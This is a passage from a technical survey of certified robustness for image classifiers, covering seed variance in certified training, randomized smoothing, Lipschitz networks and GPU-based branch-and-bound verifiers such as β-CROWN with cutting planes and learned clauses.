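Certified training doesn't necessarily make a network more robust than adversarial training. In all three tasks, the adversarially trained network withstood the attack on more images than the networks given certified training. We don't know on how many of those images it is truly robust, because the verifier could reach a result for so few of them.

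De Palma estimates that verifying the CC-Dist networks adds 30 hours on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, 3 hours at 8/255 and 77 hours on TinyImageNet, with a limit of ten minutes per image. Verifying the corresponding CC-IBP networks takes slightly more than half as long, so part of the gain from distillation comes from networks that are harder to verify.

### How much depends on the random seed

Many papers in this field claim gains of a few points or less from a single training run. In *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, Le and Cao (2026) tested how much such results depend on chance. They trained ten small residual networks on MNIST that differed only in their random seed, stopping each one when it reached 99.4% test accuracy. They did the same on a NASA dataset for recognising frost in pictures of Mars, with a threshold of 84%. They then ran the verifier α,β-CROWN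 on 100 test inputs per network, with a limit of five minutes per input.

On MNIST, the networks' accuracies had a standard deviation of only 0.057 points, but their certified accuracies at ε = 0.007 averaged 54.3% with a standard deviation of 28.9 points. On the Mars pictures, the standard deviation of certified accuracy ranged from 4.9 to 11.8 points, depending on the radius. Le and Cao compared these figures with 11 papers on certified robustness. None of the papers reported confidence intervals, and the largest improvement in any of them was 9.85 points.

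They also split the 100 inputs into halves to test whether seeds that scored well on one half also scored well on the other. On MNIST, the networks' scores on the two halves had a correlation of at least 96.6%, so the differences between networks were real. On the Mars pictures, the correlation fell as low as 31.1%. Much of the spread in scores there may come from the small sample. If every network had an independent 50% chance of passing on each input, the scores would still have a standard deviation of 5 percentage points.

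The comparison with the 11 papers is weaker than it looks, because Le and Cao trained their networks with the ordinary cross-entropy loss. That loss does not control the bounds, so networks trained from different seeds can have very different bounds. Le and Cao also measured at radii where certified accuracy falls steeply, so small differences between networks have their largest effect. Certified training is usually far more stable. De Palma's confidence intervals imply a standard deviation between runs of about a quarter of a point on CIFAR-10 at 2/255. When Jovanović and colleagues experimented with very slightly widened intervals, four seeds gave standard deviations of 0.3 to 0.6 points on MNIST. The spread rose above 10 points only where training was close to failing.

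Even that smaller variation casts doubt on some published gains. If each run has a standard deviation of a quarter of a point, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of about a third of a point. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, SABR improved on earlier certified accuracy by 0.87 points, which is probably a real gain. CC-IBP's later gain of 0.50 points is less certain, and the 0.14 points reported for STAPS, a method from 2023, could easily be chance.

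Tuning can matter as much as the seed. *CTBENCH* gave older methods the same training schedule, verifier and careful tuning as newer ones, and the newer methods' claimed advantage shrank significantly. A retuned MTL-IBP network reached 27.73% certified accuracy on TinyImageNet, only 0.15 points below the CC-Dist run De Palma compared it with, although its standard accuracy was almost eight points lower. Comparing methods on certified accuracy alone can therefore mislead, and *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026) uses multi-objective optimisation to search for settings that do well on several measures at once. De Palma, like most researchers in the field, also tuned on the images used for the final evaluation, which tends to make every method in the table look slightly better than it would on new images.

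## Certificates for ImageNet classifiers from sampling and Lipschitz constants (2019–2026)

Certified training produced deterministic proofs only for ImageNet images shrunk to 64 × 64 pixels. Two other methods, randomized smoothing and Lipschitz networks, worked at the usual 224 × 224 pixels because neither computes ranges for individual neurons. Randomized smoothing treats the network as a black box and measures how stable its answers are under random noise. Lipschitz networks limit how much each layer can magnify a change in its input, so a single number bounds the change in the whole network's output. Both methods naturally give a certified radius in the L2 norm.

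### A vote among noisy copies

Randomized smoothing turns any base classifier f into a new classifier g. To classify an image x, g looks at copies of x with independent Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ added to every pixel value, and returns the class that f gives most often. Let p_A be the probability of that class and p_B the probability of the runner-up. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that g gives the same answer everywhere within the L2 radius

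$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\bigl(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\bigr).$$

Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a position on the standard normal curve, so Φ⁻¹(0.5) = 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.9) ≈ 1.28. The runner-up's probability is at most 1 − p_A, and using that bound for p_B gives the simpler and more cautious radius R = σΦ⁻¹(p_A).

The proof is a worst-case argument over base classifiers. Moving x by δ shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies by δ. Among all classifiers that assign class A to a share p_A of the original cloud, the one that loses the most votes has a flat decision boundary perpendicular to δ. Its share after the shift is Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖/σ), which stays above one half as long as ‖δ‖ < σΦ⁻¹(p_A). Every other base classifier with the same original share keeps at least as many votes, so the radius holds for a network of any size or architecture. No larger radius can be certified from the vote shares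 alone, because for any longer perturbation, some classifier with the same shares changes its prediction.

Nobody can compute p_A exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it by sampling:

1. Classify 100 noisy copies and take the most frequent class as the candidate A.
2. Classify 100,000 fresh noisy copies and count the votes for A.
3. From this count, compute a lower bound on p_A that holds with 99.9% confidence.
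4. If the bound exceeds one half, return A and the radius σΦ⁻¹(bound). Otherwise abstain.

Suppose σ = 0.5 and 90,000 of the 100,000 copies are classified as A. The lower bound on p_A is then about 0.897, Φ⁻¹(0.897) is about 1.265, and the certified L2 radius is 0.63. If 99,000 copies are classified as A, the radius is just over 1.1. If all of them are, it is still only 1.9, because 100,000 samples cannot rule out that a few copies in every 100,000 would be assigned to another class. The radius is therefore limited to about 3.8σ at this sample size, and certifying a larger one requires either more noise or far more samples.

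More noise makes the pictures harder to recognise. Cohen and colleagues' best certified accuracy on ImageNet was 49% at an L2 radius of 0.5, with σ = 0.25, and 12% at a radius of 3.0, with σ = 1. Raising σ from 0.25 to 1 lowered the accuracy on unperturbed pictures from 67% to 44%. A perturbation of L2 length 1.0 can change one pixel value by the full 255 brightness levels, or a thousand values by 8 levels each.

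The theorem holds however f was trained, but a network trained without noise usually misclassifies noisy copies, which makes the vote inaccurate. In *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness*, Lin, Mazumder and colleagues (2026) smoothed ImageNet classifiers with σ = 0.5 and found an accuracy of 56.5% after training with noise and 0.4% without it.

### Removing the noise first

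A denoiser allows smoothing of a classifier that was not trained on noisy images. *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues, 2022) used a diffusion model as the denoiser. A diffusion model is a kind of image generator that learns to recover pictures from noisy versions. Each noisy copy goes through the diffusion model and then an ordinary classifier. The two networks together count as the base classifier f, so the theorem applies unchanged.

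Diffusion models are trained to remove noise at many levels, so using one as the denoiser only requires picking the level that matches σ. These models generate pictures by removing noise in hundreds of small steps. Carlini and colleagues instead used the model to estimate the clean picture in a single step, which took much less computation and made classification more accurate. They suspect that the extra steps add details that were not in the original picture.

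"(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!" used two off-the-shelf networks, a denoiser with 552 million parameters and an image transformer with 305 million. At an L2 radius of 0.5, certified accuracy on ImageNet rose to 71.1%, from 57% for the best earlier method. At a radius of 3.0 it was only 13.1%, below the 23.4% that an earlier method had reached with specially trained networks.

The denoiser makes larger mistakes when the noise is heavy, and these can mislead the classifier. In *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025) search for the noise that leads to the most damaging mistakes and train the classifier on the resulting pictures. Their results are the highest in the table below, but they come from only 100 test pictures, so the standard error is more than four points. When they retrained the classifier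 on randomly chosen noise instead, as Carlini and colleagues had proposed, it reached 68% at a radius of 0.5, which is six pictures fewer than with their own method.

Each cell gives certified accuracy on ImageNet at an L2 radius, followed in brackets by the same classifier's accuracy on unperturbed pictures.

| Method | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 3.0 | Samples per picture | Test pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
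| Cohen and colleagues | 49% (67%) | 37% (57%) | 29% (57%) | 19% (44%) | 12% (44%) | 100,000 | 500 |
| Carlini and colleagues | 71.1% (82.8%) | 54.3% (77.1%) | 38.1% (77.1%) | 29.5% (60.0%) | 13.1% (60.0%) | 10,000 | 1,000 |
| Hedayatnia and colleagues | 74% (79%) | 64% (79%) | 56% (79%) | 40% (68%) | 29% (68%) | 10,000 | 100 |

Each row combines classifiers with different noise levels, but a user has to choose one of them. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) lets the noise level σ depend on the image. A first smoothed network chooses σ and certifies that the choice stays the same within some radius. A second smoothed network then classifies the image with that σ and certifies its answer within a radius of its own. The final radius is the smaller of the two, and the two error probabilities add up.

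On ImageNet the gain is modest. This system certified 60.6% of images at an L2 radius of 0.5, 48.0% at 1.0 and 17.0% at 2.0. An off-the-shelf classifier with σ fixed at 0.5 did better at the first two radii, with 64.4% and 52.4%, but certified nothing at 2.0 because the largest radius it can certify with 10,000 samples is about 3.2σ, or 1.6.

### Thousands of forward passes

Sampling takes up most of the computing time. Cohen and colleagues needed 110 seconds per ImageNet picture for a 50-layer network on one graphics card (GPU). *RRISE* (2026) gives a figure of over 1,500 GPU-hours for certifying all 50,000 ImageNet validation pictures with 100,000 samples each. Certification is still slow on newer hardware because researchers also use larger networks. Lin and colleagues measured 123.5 seconds per picture on an A100, a data-centre GPU.

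Denoisers add to this computation because they must run on every copy. Lei, Berner and colleagues (2025) report in *Robust Representation Consistency Model via Contrastive Denoising* that one method that denoises in several steps took 52 minutes to certify a single picture with 10,000 samples. They trained one network to replace both the denoiser and the classifier. Its internal representation of a picture stays nearly the same as noise is added, so one forward pass per copy is enough. Compared with the system of Carlini and colleagues, theirs raised certified accuracy on ImageNet by 5.3% on average over all radii and reduced computation by a factor of 85.

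Better statistical methods can also save time. In the comparison by Lin and colleagues, a method that has tighter confidence bounds and can stop sampling early reduced the time from 123.5 to 24.9 seconds with almost no change in certified accuracy.

Some shortcuts weaken the guarantee. Lin and colleagues replace the noisy forward passes with a formula that approximates the distribution of votes, and sample from that approximation. They report 67.0% accuracy for an ImageNet classifier trained without noise, but the real vote among noisy copies was correct on only 0.4% of images for a classifier trained the same way. The formula evidently does not describe the real vote, so a radius computed from it does not certify the smoothed classifier.

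Predicting a class without a radius takes much less computation. Cohen and colleagues classified an ImageNet picture in 0.15 seconds using 100 noisy copies, but the procedure abstained on 12% of pictures because the vote was too close. It abstained on 1% with 10,000 copies.

### What the radius guarantees

A smoothing certificate can be wrong because of unlucky sampling. At the usual setting, each image has at most a 0.1% chance of receiving a radius that is too large, so a thousand certificates include at most one false one on average. More samples can reduce this risk but cannot eliminate it.

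The certificate also applies only to g, the majority vote, and not to the base network f run without noise. Even g can only be estimated by sampling, and Cohen and colleagues point out that an attacker inside the certified radius can bring the vote close to a tie. The true majority is still correct, but a prediction from a limited number of noisy copies will then often abstain.

These certificates are weakest in the L∞ norm, which most of the other verifiers use. In d dimensions, an L2 ball of radius R contains the L∞ ball of radius ε only if ε ≤ R/√d. A full-sized ImageNet picture has 150,528 values, so √d is about 388. An L2 radius of 1.0 therefore guarantees an L∞ radius of only about 0.66/255, less than one brightness level. An L∞ radius of 8/255 would require an L2 radius of 12.2. With 100,000 samples, this requires noise with a standard deviation σ of at least 3.2, more than three times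 the whole brightness range.

Cohen and colleagues proved that, for Gaussian noise, the region one can certify from the vote shares is exactly an L2 ball, so no better conversion exists. Blum, Dick and colleagues argued in 2020 that other noise distributions have the same difficulty with high-dimensional images. Higher resolution helps somewhat because σ can grow with it. Cohen and colleagues note that a larger version of the same picture stays recognisable under more noise.

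At small L∞ radii, smoothing is still competitive. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) attributes state-of-the-art L∞ results to converting L2 certificates. For example, CIFAR-10 images have 3,072 values, so an L2 radius of 0.43 covers an L∞ radius of 2/255. Carlini and colleagues used smoothing to certify 65.5% of test images at an L2 radius of 0.5, slightly more than the 64.43% that De Palma's distilled networks reached at 2/255 with a deterministic proof. Carlini's classifier had the advantage of pretraining on a much larger set of images.

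The order reverses at 8/255, which requires an L2 radius of 1.74. The dual system of Sun and colleagues certifies about 9% of images at that radius, while deterministic methods certify about 35%.

### Margin divided by Lipschitz constant

Smoothing works because it limits how fast the vote can change. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) shows that Φ⁻¹ of a smoothed probability changes by at most 1/σ per unit of L2 distance, and that the radius formula follows from this bound. A Lipschitz network has such a limit built into its layers, so certifying it requires no sampling.

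Suppose that the margin m has the Lipschitz constant K, so that moving the input by a distance r changes m by at most Kr. Then for every x′,

$$m(x') \;\ge\; m(x) - K\,\lVert x' - x\rVert_2 ,$$

and the right-hand side is positive whenever ‖x′ − x‖₂ < m(x)/K. The certified L2 radius is therefore the margin divided by the Lipschitz constant. When there are several classes, researchers usually know a constant L for the whole vector of scores. The difference between two scores can change √2 times as fast as the vector, so the radius is the smallest margin divided by √2 L. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) states the corresponding result for other norms.

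The Lipschitz constant of a chain of layers is at most the product of the layers' constants. A ReLU never increases the distance between two inputs, so its constant is 1. The L2 constant of a linear layer is the largest singular value of its weight matrix, which is the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch a vector.

In the two-neuron example, the first matrix has rows (1, 1) and (1, −1) and stretches every vector by √2. The last layer computes 2.5 − h₁ − h₂ and also has Lipschitz constant √2, so the product is K = 2. The margin at (0, 0) is 2.5, which gives a certified L2 radius of 2.5/2 = 1.25. This radius is exact because the margin is 0 at (1.25, 0). Smoothing the same network with σ = 0.5 gives a radius of about 1.245 if the vote probabilities are known exactly.

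Neither radius proves the original property, because the corners of the square lie √2 (about 1.41) from the centre, outside the certified circle. The network is robust on the whole square, but the largest square that fits inside the circle reaches only to 0.88 in each coordinate.

The product of the layers' constants is rarely this accurate. If one layer doubles the first coordinate and halves the second, and the next does the opposite, together they change nothing, so the true constant is 1, but the product of their constants is 4. Over dozens of layers such errors multiply, and the resulting radius is close to zero. Tighter estimates exist, including ones computed part by part, but they cannot certify a large radius if the network really is sensitive. Brau and colleagues show a CIFAR-10 image on which an ordinary 56-layer network has a margin of 10.2 that falls to zero within an L2 distance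 of about 0.07. A Lipschitz network whose margin falls much more slowly certified a radius of 0.24 for the same image.

### Layers that preserve length

Orthogonal matrices avoid the waste. An orthogonal matrix W satisfies WᵀW = I, so it rotates or reflects vectors without changing their length. No layer stretches a direction that another shrinks, and the product of the Lipschitz constants is exactly 1. The first matrix of the two-neuron example is √2 times an orthogonal matrix, which is partly why the example's bound is exact.

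Gradient descent does not keep a matrix orthogonal, and Brau and colleagues sort the remedies by where they act:

- A penalty such as ‖WᵀW − I‖² in the loss pulls the weights towards orthogonality. It is simple, but the weights only come close, so the constant is not guaranteed to be 1.
- A formula can turn any matrix θ into an orthogonal one. For example, θ − θᵀ is antisymmetric, and the matrix exponential of an antisymmetric matrix is always orthogonal. Training then adjusts θ freely.
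- The optimiser itself can move only along the set of orthogonal matrices, by multiplying W at each step by another orthogonal matrix.

Near-orthogonal layers guarantee only that no singular value exceeds 1, which is enough for a valid certificate. The AOL layer, for instance, divides each column of θ by the square root of the sum of the absolute values in the corresponding row of θᵀθ. For the matrix with rows (1, 1) and (1, −1), this divides every entry by √2 and gives an orthogonal matrix, but in general the result may shrink some directions. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) reports that such layers still end up nearly orthogonal after training.

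Convolutions are harder, because a filter with orthogonal weights may not preserve the length of the whole image. Several methods impose orthogonality after a Fourier transform, which requires two transforms per layer. Hu and colleagues proved that a single-channel convolution with wrap-around edges and a stride of one preserves all distances only if its filter has one non-zero entry, equal to 1 or −1. Such a filter only shifts the image and possibly flips its sign. LipNeXt therefore uses no convolutions. It shifts some channels by one pixel in each direction and mixes the channels with orthogonal matrices.

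The choice of activation also matters because a ReLU sets negative values to zero, which reduces the signal's norm. Many networks with small Lipschitz constants therefore use sorting or absolute values instead. LipNeXt takes the absolute value of a fixed fraction of its channels and leaves the others unchanged.

A small Lipschitz constant does not guarantee useful radii, because the margins may also be small. Training must therefore push each margin above √2 Lε for the desired radius ε. One method adds an extra class whose score is the second-highest original score plus √2 Lε. If the correct class still scores highest, the network's prediction is certified at radius ε, so ordinary classification training with the extra class also trains for certification.

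### Lipschitz networks on ImageNet

LiResNet (2023), which shares two designers with LipNeXt, brought this approach to ImageNet. Later networks improved on it with better layers, more parameters and extra training images generated by diffusion models. The figures below come from the comparison by Hu and colleagues, who trained separate networks for the two radii. The radius 36/255, or about 0.14, is the usual choice for Lipschitz networks.

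| Network | Parameters | Generated pictures | Accuracy, trained for L2 36/255 | Certified, L2 36/255 | Accuracy, trained for L2 1.0 | Certified, L2 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiResNet (2023) | 51 million | No | 45.6% | 35.0% | 18.8% | 14.2% |
| LiResNet++ (2024) | 83 million | Yes | 49.0% | 38.3% | – | – |
| BRONet (2025) | 86 million | No | 49.3% | 37.6% | – | – |
| BRONet (2025) | 86 million | Yes | 52.3% | 40.7% | – | – |
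| LipNeXt (2026) | 1 billion | No | 55.9% | 40.3% | 40.2% | 21.1% |
| LipNeXt (2026) | 2 billion | No | 57.0% | 41.2% | 41.0% | 22.4% |

At the smaller radius, the largest LipNeXt certified only half a point more than BRONet trained with generated images, although LipNeXt has 23 times as many parameters. LipNeXt did not use generated images, which had raised BRONet's result by three points. The gain at a radius of 1.0 is much larger, but only LiResNet is available for comparison.

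Hu and colleagues also tested the effect of network size on certified accuracy, using 400 of the thousand ImageNet classes and an L2 radius of 1.0. With 32 layers, quadrupling the width raised certified accuracy from 22.9% to 30.0%, and the gains had not levelled off. Increasing the depth from 32 to 128 layers at a fixed width raised it only from 26.2% to 26.8%. Low-precision arithmetic makes the large networks practical to train. On a machine with eight H100 GPUs, one pass through the ImageNet training set took 8.9 minutes for the network with a billion parameters and 10.5 minutes for BRONet.

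### Accuracy against cost

Smoothing certifies many more ImageNet images than a Lipschitz network does, but the Lipschitz network gives a stronger guarantee with a tiny fraction of the computation. The next table compares them at the only radius with results for both.

| ImageNet, L2 radius 1.0 | Smoothing, Cohen and colleagues | Smoothing, Hedayatnia and colleagues | LipNeXt, 2 billion parameters |
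|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on unperturbed pictures | 57% | 79% | 41.0% |
| Certified accuracy | 37% | 64% | 22.4% |
| Forward passes per certificate | 100,100 | 10,100, each with a denoiser | 1 |
| Guarantee | 99.9% confidence | 99.9% confidence | Certain, apart from rounding errors |
| What it covers | The majority vote | The majority vote | The network itself |

The gap in certified accuracy between sampling and Lipschitz methods is not closing quickly. The first sampling-based classifiers of Cohen and colleagues certified 49% of ImageNet images at an L2 radius of 0.5, more than the largest LipNeXt certifies at 0.14. The later diffusion-based systems lead partly because they build on networks pretrained on large datasets. The two approaches are closer on CIFAR-10, where LipNeXt, trained with generated images, certified 55.8% of images at an L2 radius of 108/255 (0.42), and the fine-tuned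 system of Carlini and colleagues certified 65.5% at 0.5.

Lipschitz networks may be the better choice for a system that must certify each answer as it gives it, because they need only one forward pass and few applications can wait two minutes per image for smoothing. However, the Lipschitz approach excludes most standard architectures. The attention layers of transformers have no finite Lipschitz constant, since they multiply the input by itself. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional Lipschitz networks. Smoothing does not restrict the architecture, and Carlini and colleagues used an off-the-shelf transformer as their ImageNet classifier.

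## Branch-and-bound on graphics processors (2020–2026)

Mixed-integer solvers are complete but slow, because they solve a linear program for every case they examine. Bound propagation is fast, but it often produces a negative bound, which does not show whether the network is robust. From 2020, researchers combined the two by keeping the case-by-case search of the exact solvers but bounding each case with fast methods that run on a GPU, which can process many cases at once. The resulting verifiers are complete and solve many problems on which the earlier solvers ran out of time.

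### The search loop

The search keeps a list of open cases, which at first contains only the whole perturbation set. It then repeats these steps:

1. Compute a lower bound on the margin in each open case.
2. Discard every case with a positive bound, because that bound proves it.
3. In each remaining case, choose an unstable neuron.
4. Split the case in two. The neuron's input is at least 0 in one half and at most 0 in the other, so the neuron is linear in both and needs no relaxation there.

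The search has proved the property once no open cases remain. If a case still has a negative minimum after the search has split every unstable neuron, that case contains a counterexample. Most verifiers run an attack first, since a single counterexample makes the search unnecessary. If a user stops the search early, the smallest bound among the open cases is still a valid lower bound on the margin over the whole set.

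In the two-neuron example, CROWN's first bound is −0.5, so the search splits on h₁. If x₁ + x₂ ≤ 0, then h₁ = 0 and h₂ is at most 2, which proves this case. If x₁ + x₂ ≥ 0, then h₁ = x₁ + x₂, but the upper line for h₂ still allows a sum of 3, so the search splits this case on h₂. If x₁ − x₂ ≥ 0, then h₁ + h₂ = 2x₁ ≤ 2. If x₁ − x₂ ≤ 0, then h₂ = 0 and h₁ + h₂ = x₁ + x₂ ≤ 2. The sum is at most 2 in all three cases, so the margin is at least 0.5 everywhere.

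The cases in a branch-and-bound search differ only in which neurons the search has fixed, so a program can stack hundreds or thousands of them, within the limits of GPU memory, and apply the same matrix multiplications to all of them at once. Linear programming solvers are hard to run this way.

### Split constraints as multipliers

CROWN uses only part of the information from a split. In the case x₁ + x₂ ≤ 0, it sets h₁ to 0 but still minimises over the whole square, including the half where x₁ + x₂ is positive. This did not affect the result above. But suppose a third neuron has input x₁ + 0.5x₂. Over the square, this input reaches 1.5 at (1, 1), a point that the case excludes. Its largest value within the case is 0.5, at (1, −1).

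Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Beta-CROWN*, recovered this information with one multiplier per split. Since x₁ + x₂ is never positive in this case, subtracting β(x₁ + x₂) for any β ≥ 0 can only raise the quantity to be bounded:

$$x_1 + 0.5x_2 \;\le\; (1-\beta)\,x_1 + (0.5-\beta)\,x_2 \;\le\; |1-\beta| + |0.5-\beta| .$$

At β = 0 the bound is 1.5, as in CROWN. At β = 0.2 it is 1.1, and any β from 0.5 to 1 gives the exact value of 0.5. At β = 2 the bound is 2.5, which is loose but still valid.

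The same step fits into CROWN's backward pass. Suppose that the pass has reached layer i and has a linear lower bound on the margin with the coefficients A for the layer's outputs. CROWN replaces the outputs by their lines, which multiplies the coefficients by a diagonal matrix D of slopes. β-CROWN then adds βᵀS, where S is diagonal with −1 for a neuron that the search has fixed on, +1 for one fixed off and 0 for the others. Each added term is at most 0 within the case, so the result is still a lower bound. Substituting the layer's weights W gives the coefficients for the previous layer:

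$$A' = (A D + \beta^{\top} S)\,W .$$

At the input, the multipliers from all layers enter linearly. Over an L∞ ball of radius ε around x₀, the lower bound on the margin is

$$g(\beta) = (a + P\beta)^{\top} x_0 + q^{\top}\beta + c - \varepsilon\,\lVert a + P\beta \rVert_1 ,$$

where a, P, q and c depend on the weights, the slopes and the neurons' ranges. This function is concave in β, so a few steps of gradient ascent improve it, and the program resets any negative multiplier to 0. It adjusts the slopes of the lower lines at the same time.

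Wang and colleagues proved that the best slopes and multipliers give the same bound as a linear program with the split constraints, if both use the same ranges for the neurons. β-CROWN can get a tighter bound than that linear program by optimising the ranges too. Separate variables for every neuron's range would make the problem too large, so neurons in the same layer share variables.

The multipliers also make the search complete. Some combinations of splits contradict each other, and CROWN may return a negative bound for a case that contains no inputs. Suppose one neuron has the input x₁ − 0.5 and is on, while another has the input x₁ + 0.5 and is off. No x₁ satisfies both conditions. With the same β for both splits, the added terms add up to β(0.5 − x₁) + β(x₁ + 0.5) = β, so the bound grows without limit as β grows, and the search discards the case.

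The next table covers 100 properties for each of the three CIFAR-10 networks on which Bunel and colleagues tested Lagrangian decomposition. Each cell gives the mean time, the mean number of cases and the share of properties that reached the one-hour limit. The figures for older methods come from their own papers, so the hardware differs. The last two rows are for the discussion of cutting planes below.

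| Bounding method | Base network | Wide network | Deep network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear programming | 2,368 s, 1,021, 36% | 2,871 s, 813, 49% | 2,751 s, 401, 39% |
| Lagrangian decomposition, GPU | 808 s, 195,480, 20% | 506 s, 74,203, 10% | 266 s, 12,723, 4% |
| CROWN without split constraints, GPU | 695 s, 119,523, 17% | 496 s, 80,520, 9% | 106 s, 2,455, 1% |
| β-CROWN, GPU | 118 s, 208,018, 3% | 78 s, 116,913, 2% | 5.7 s, 41, 0% |
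| Mixed-integer solver with α-CROWN ranges | 336 s, 8,523, 3% | 204 s, 2,030, 0% | 77 s, 1,364, 0% |
| GCP-CROWN | 4.1 s, 2,581, 0% | 3.0 s, 2,095, 0% | 3.9 s, 111, 0% |

On the Base network, β-CROWN bounded about 4,000 times as many cases per second as the linear programming verifier. It outperformed the older GPU methods partly because it used a better rule for choosing which neurons to split. With the older rule, β-CROWN took 226 seconds on the Base network and timed out on 6% of the properties.

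This speed also mattered more than tighter relaxations. PRIMA, a verifier that overcomes the convex relaxation barrier by relaxing several neurons jointly, certified 51.0% of 1,000 images for an MNIST network with five layers of 100 neurons. β-CROWN certified 69.9% in less time, and an attack showed that at most 84.2% were robust. On a much larger convolutional network for MNIST, β-CROWN certified 79.3%, close to the attack's upper bound of 80.4%. The small fully connected network was harder to verify, as in the experiments of Tjeng and colleagues.

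### Cutting planes

On the Base and Wide networks in the table above, the mixed-integer solver examined far fewer cases than β-CROWN and settled every property of the Wide network. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *General Cutting Planes for Bound-Propagation-Based Neural Network Verification*, traced this to the solver's *cutting planes*, or cuts. A cut is a linear inequality that every real run of the network satisfies but some points of the relaxation violate.

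The inequalities h₁ ≤ 1 + x₂ and h₂ ≤ 1 − x₂, which passed the relaxation barrier earlier, are cuts for the two-neuron example. Like splits, they can enter a bound through multipliers. With a multiplier of 1 for each,

$$m \;\ge\; 2.5 - h_1 - h_2 + (h_1 - x_2 - 1) + (h_2 + x_2 - 1) \;=\; 0.5 ,$$

because neither bracket is positive in a real run. The property follows without any split.

GCP-CROWN extends bound propagation to arbitrary cuts, which are extra inequalities that may involve neurons from several layers and the on/off variables of the mixed-integer encoding. β-CROWN is the special case in which the splits are the only extra inequalities. The commercial solver CPLEX generates the cuts on the CPU, with its own branching switched off, while the search runs on the GPU and adds new cuts as they arrive. The search takes the easiest cases first so that the hard ones benefit from later,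 stronger cuts. On the Base network, the method reduced the mean number of cases from 208,018 to 2,581.

For larger networks, the solver may not produce a single cut before the time limit. Zhou, Brix and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-bound Inferred Cutting Planes*, take the cuts from the search itself. Their method, BICCOS, uses the fact that a proved case rules out a combination of neuron states. If the case with neurons 1 and 3 both off contains no counterexample, then any counterexample must satisfy

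$$a_1 + a_3 \ge 1 ,$$

where a is 1 for a neuron that is on and 0 for one that is off. This inequality can tighten a bound even where the search has not yet split either neuron, because the relaxation lets a₁ and a₃ take values between 0 and 1.

Such a cut is useless in the tree that produced it, because every other open case branched off the path to the proved one and so already contradicts one of that path's decisions. BICCOS therefore drops decisions that seem to have little influence and checks whether the bound stays positive. If it does, the shorter cut also applies elsewhere in the tree. Before the main search, BICCOS also grows many shallow trees that start with different neurons and collects cuts from all of them.

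The two-neuron example shows why dropping decisions helps. Suppose the search splits on h₂ first and then proves the case with h₂ on and h₁ off. The proof needs only h₁ = 0, because h₂ cannot exceed 2 anyway. Without the decision about h₂, the cut becomes a₁ = 1, which holds everywhere.

### Learned clauses and probing

Programs for logical satisfiability have long used failed cases in a similar way, but they store a clause such as "neuron 1 is on or neuron 3 is on" instead of an inequality. *E-Globe* (Li, Kazi and colleagues, 2026) counts NeuralSAT (Duong and colleagues, 2023) among the verifiers that work this way. NeuralSAT represents the state of each ReLU by a Boolean variable. A logical solver proposes states, and bound propagation checks whether they could allow a counterexample. If it rules one out, NeuralSAT learns a clause that forbids that combination of states. Later in the search,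 once neuron 1 is off, the clause above forces neuron 3 on without a split. Unlike the inequality in BICCOS, the clause has no effect while both neurons are undecided.

In the 2024 competition, NeuralSAT and α,β-CROWN each proved 138 ACAS Xu properties, but NeuralSAT took 1,317 seconds and α,β-CROWN took 281. Marabou, the successor to Reluplex, also learns clauses. When it proves a case, it finds a combination of the case's inequalities that adds up to a contradiction, then omits from the clause any decision that does not contribute to the contradiction.

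The search learns such clauses only after it has proved a case. Davis and Wu (2026), in *Learning Lookahead Lemmas for Neural Network Verification*, look for them before the search begins. Their method fixes each unstable neuron on and then off, and runs a quick round of bound propagation each time. If one state rules out a counterexample, any counterexample must have the neuron in the other state. If fixing one neuron forces the state of another, the method stores that implication. The verifier later uses these facts to discard cases and shorten learned clauses. A contradiction that follows from the stored implications alone depends on at most two decisions, so a clause of any length can shrink to two literals.

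Probing alone settles the two-neuron example. With h₁ off, the sum h₁ + h₂ cannot exceed 2, so h₁ must be on in any counterexample. The same holds for h₂. With both on, the sum is 2x₁, which is at most 2, so no counterexample exists.

In Marabou, probing raised the number of proved properties from 99 to 124 on ACAS Xu and from 102 to 137 on MNIST networks. On a language benchmark, it raised the number of proofs from 242 to 266 but lowered the number of counterexamples found from 596 to 575, probably because the search visited the cases in a different order. In α,β-CROWN, which already has stronger bounds and BICCOS, probing added one to four proofs on each of four benchmarks with 200 properties. On one of them, the mean number of cases fell from 9,096 to 2,652, but the mean time fell only from 17.9 to 16.1 seconds. A verifier can also keep learned conflicts for later queries about the same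 network.

### Clipping the input region

Loose ranges for the hidden neurons weaken the bound in every case. β-CROWN can recompute these ranges after each split, but in practice verifiers compute them once at the start and keep them, because the hidden neurons far outnumber the outputs. *Clip-and-Verify* (Zhou, Chavez and colleagues, 2025) reports that a full update can take 10 seconds per case for a network with hidden layers of 4,096, 2,048 and 100 neurons. Re-evaluating the stored linear bounds over a smaller input box takes 0.3 seconds.

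Clip-and-Verify obtains the smaller box from inequalities that the search has already computed. If a case fixes a neuron on, and CROWN's upper bound on the neuron's input is A·x + c, then every network input x in that case satisfies A·x + c ≥ 0. *Relaxed clipping* shrinks the box as far as this inequality allows. *Complete clipping* uses the inequality as a constraint when computing the best bound on a chosen neuron.

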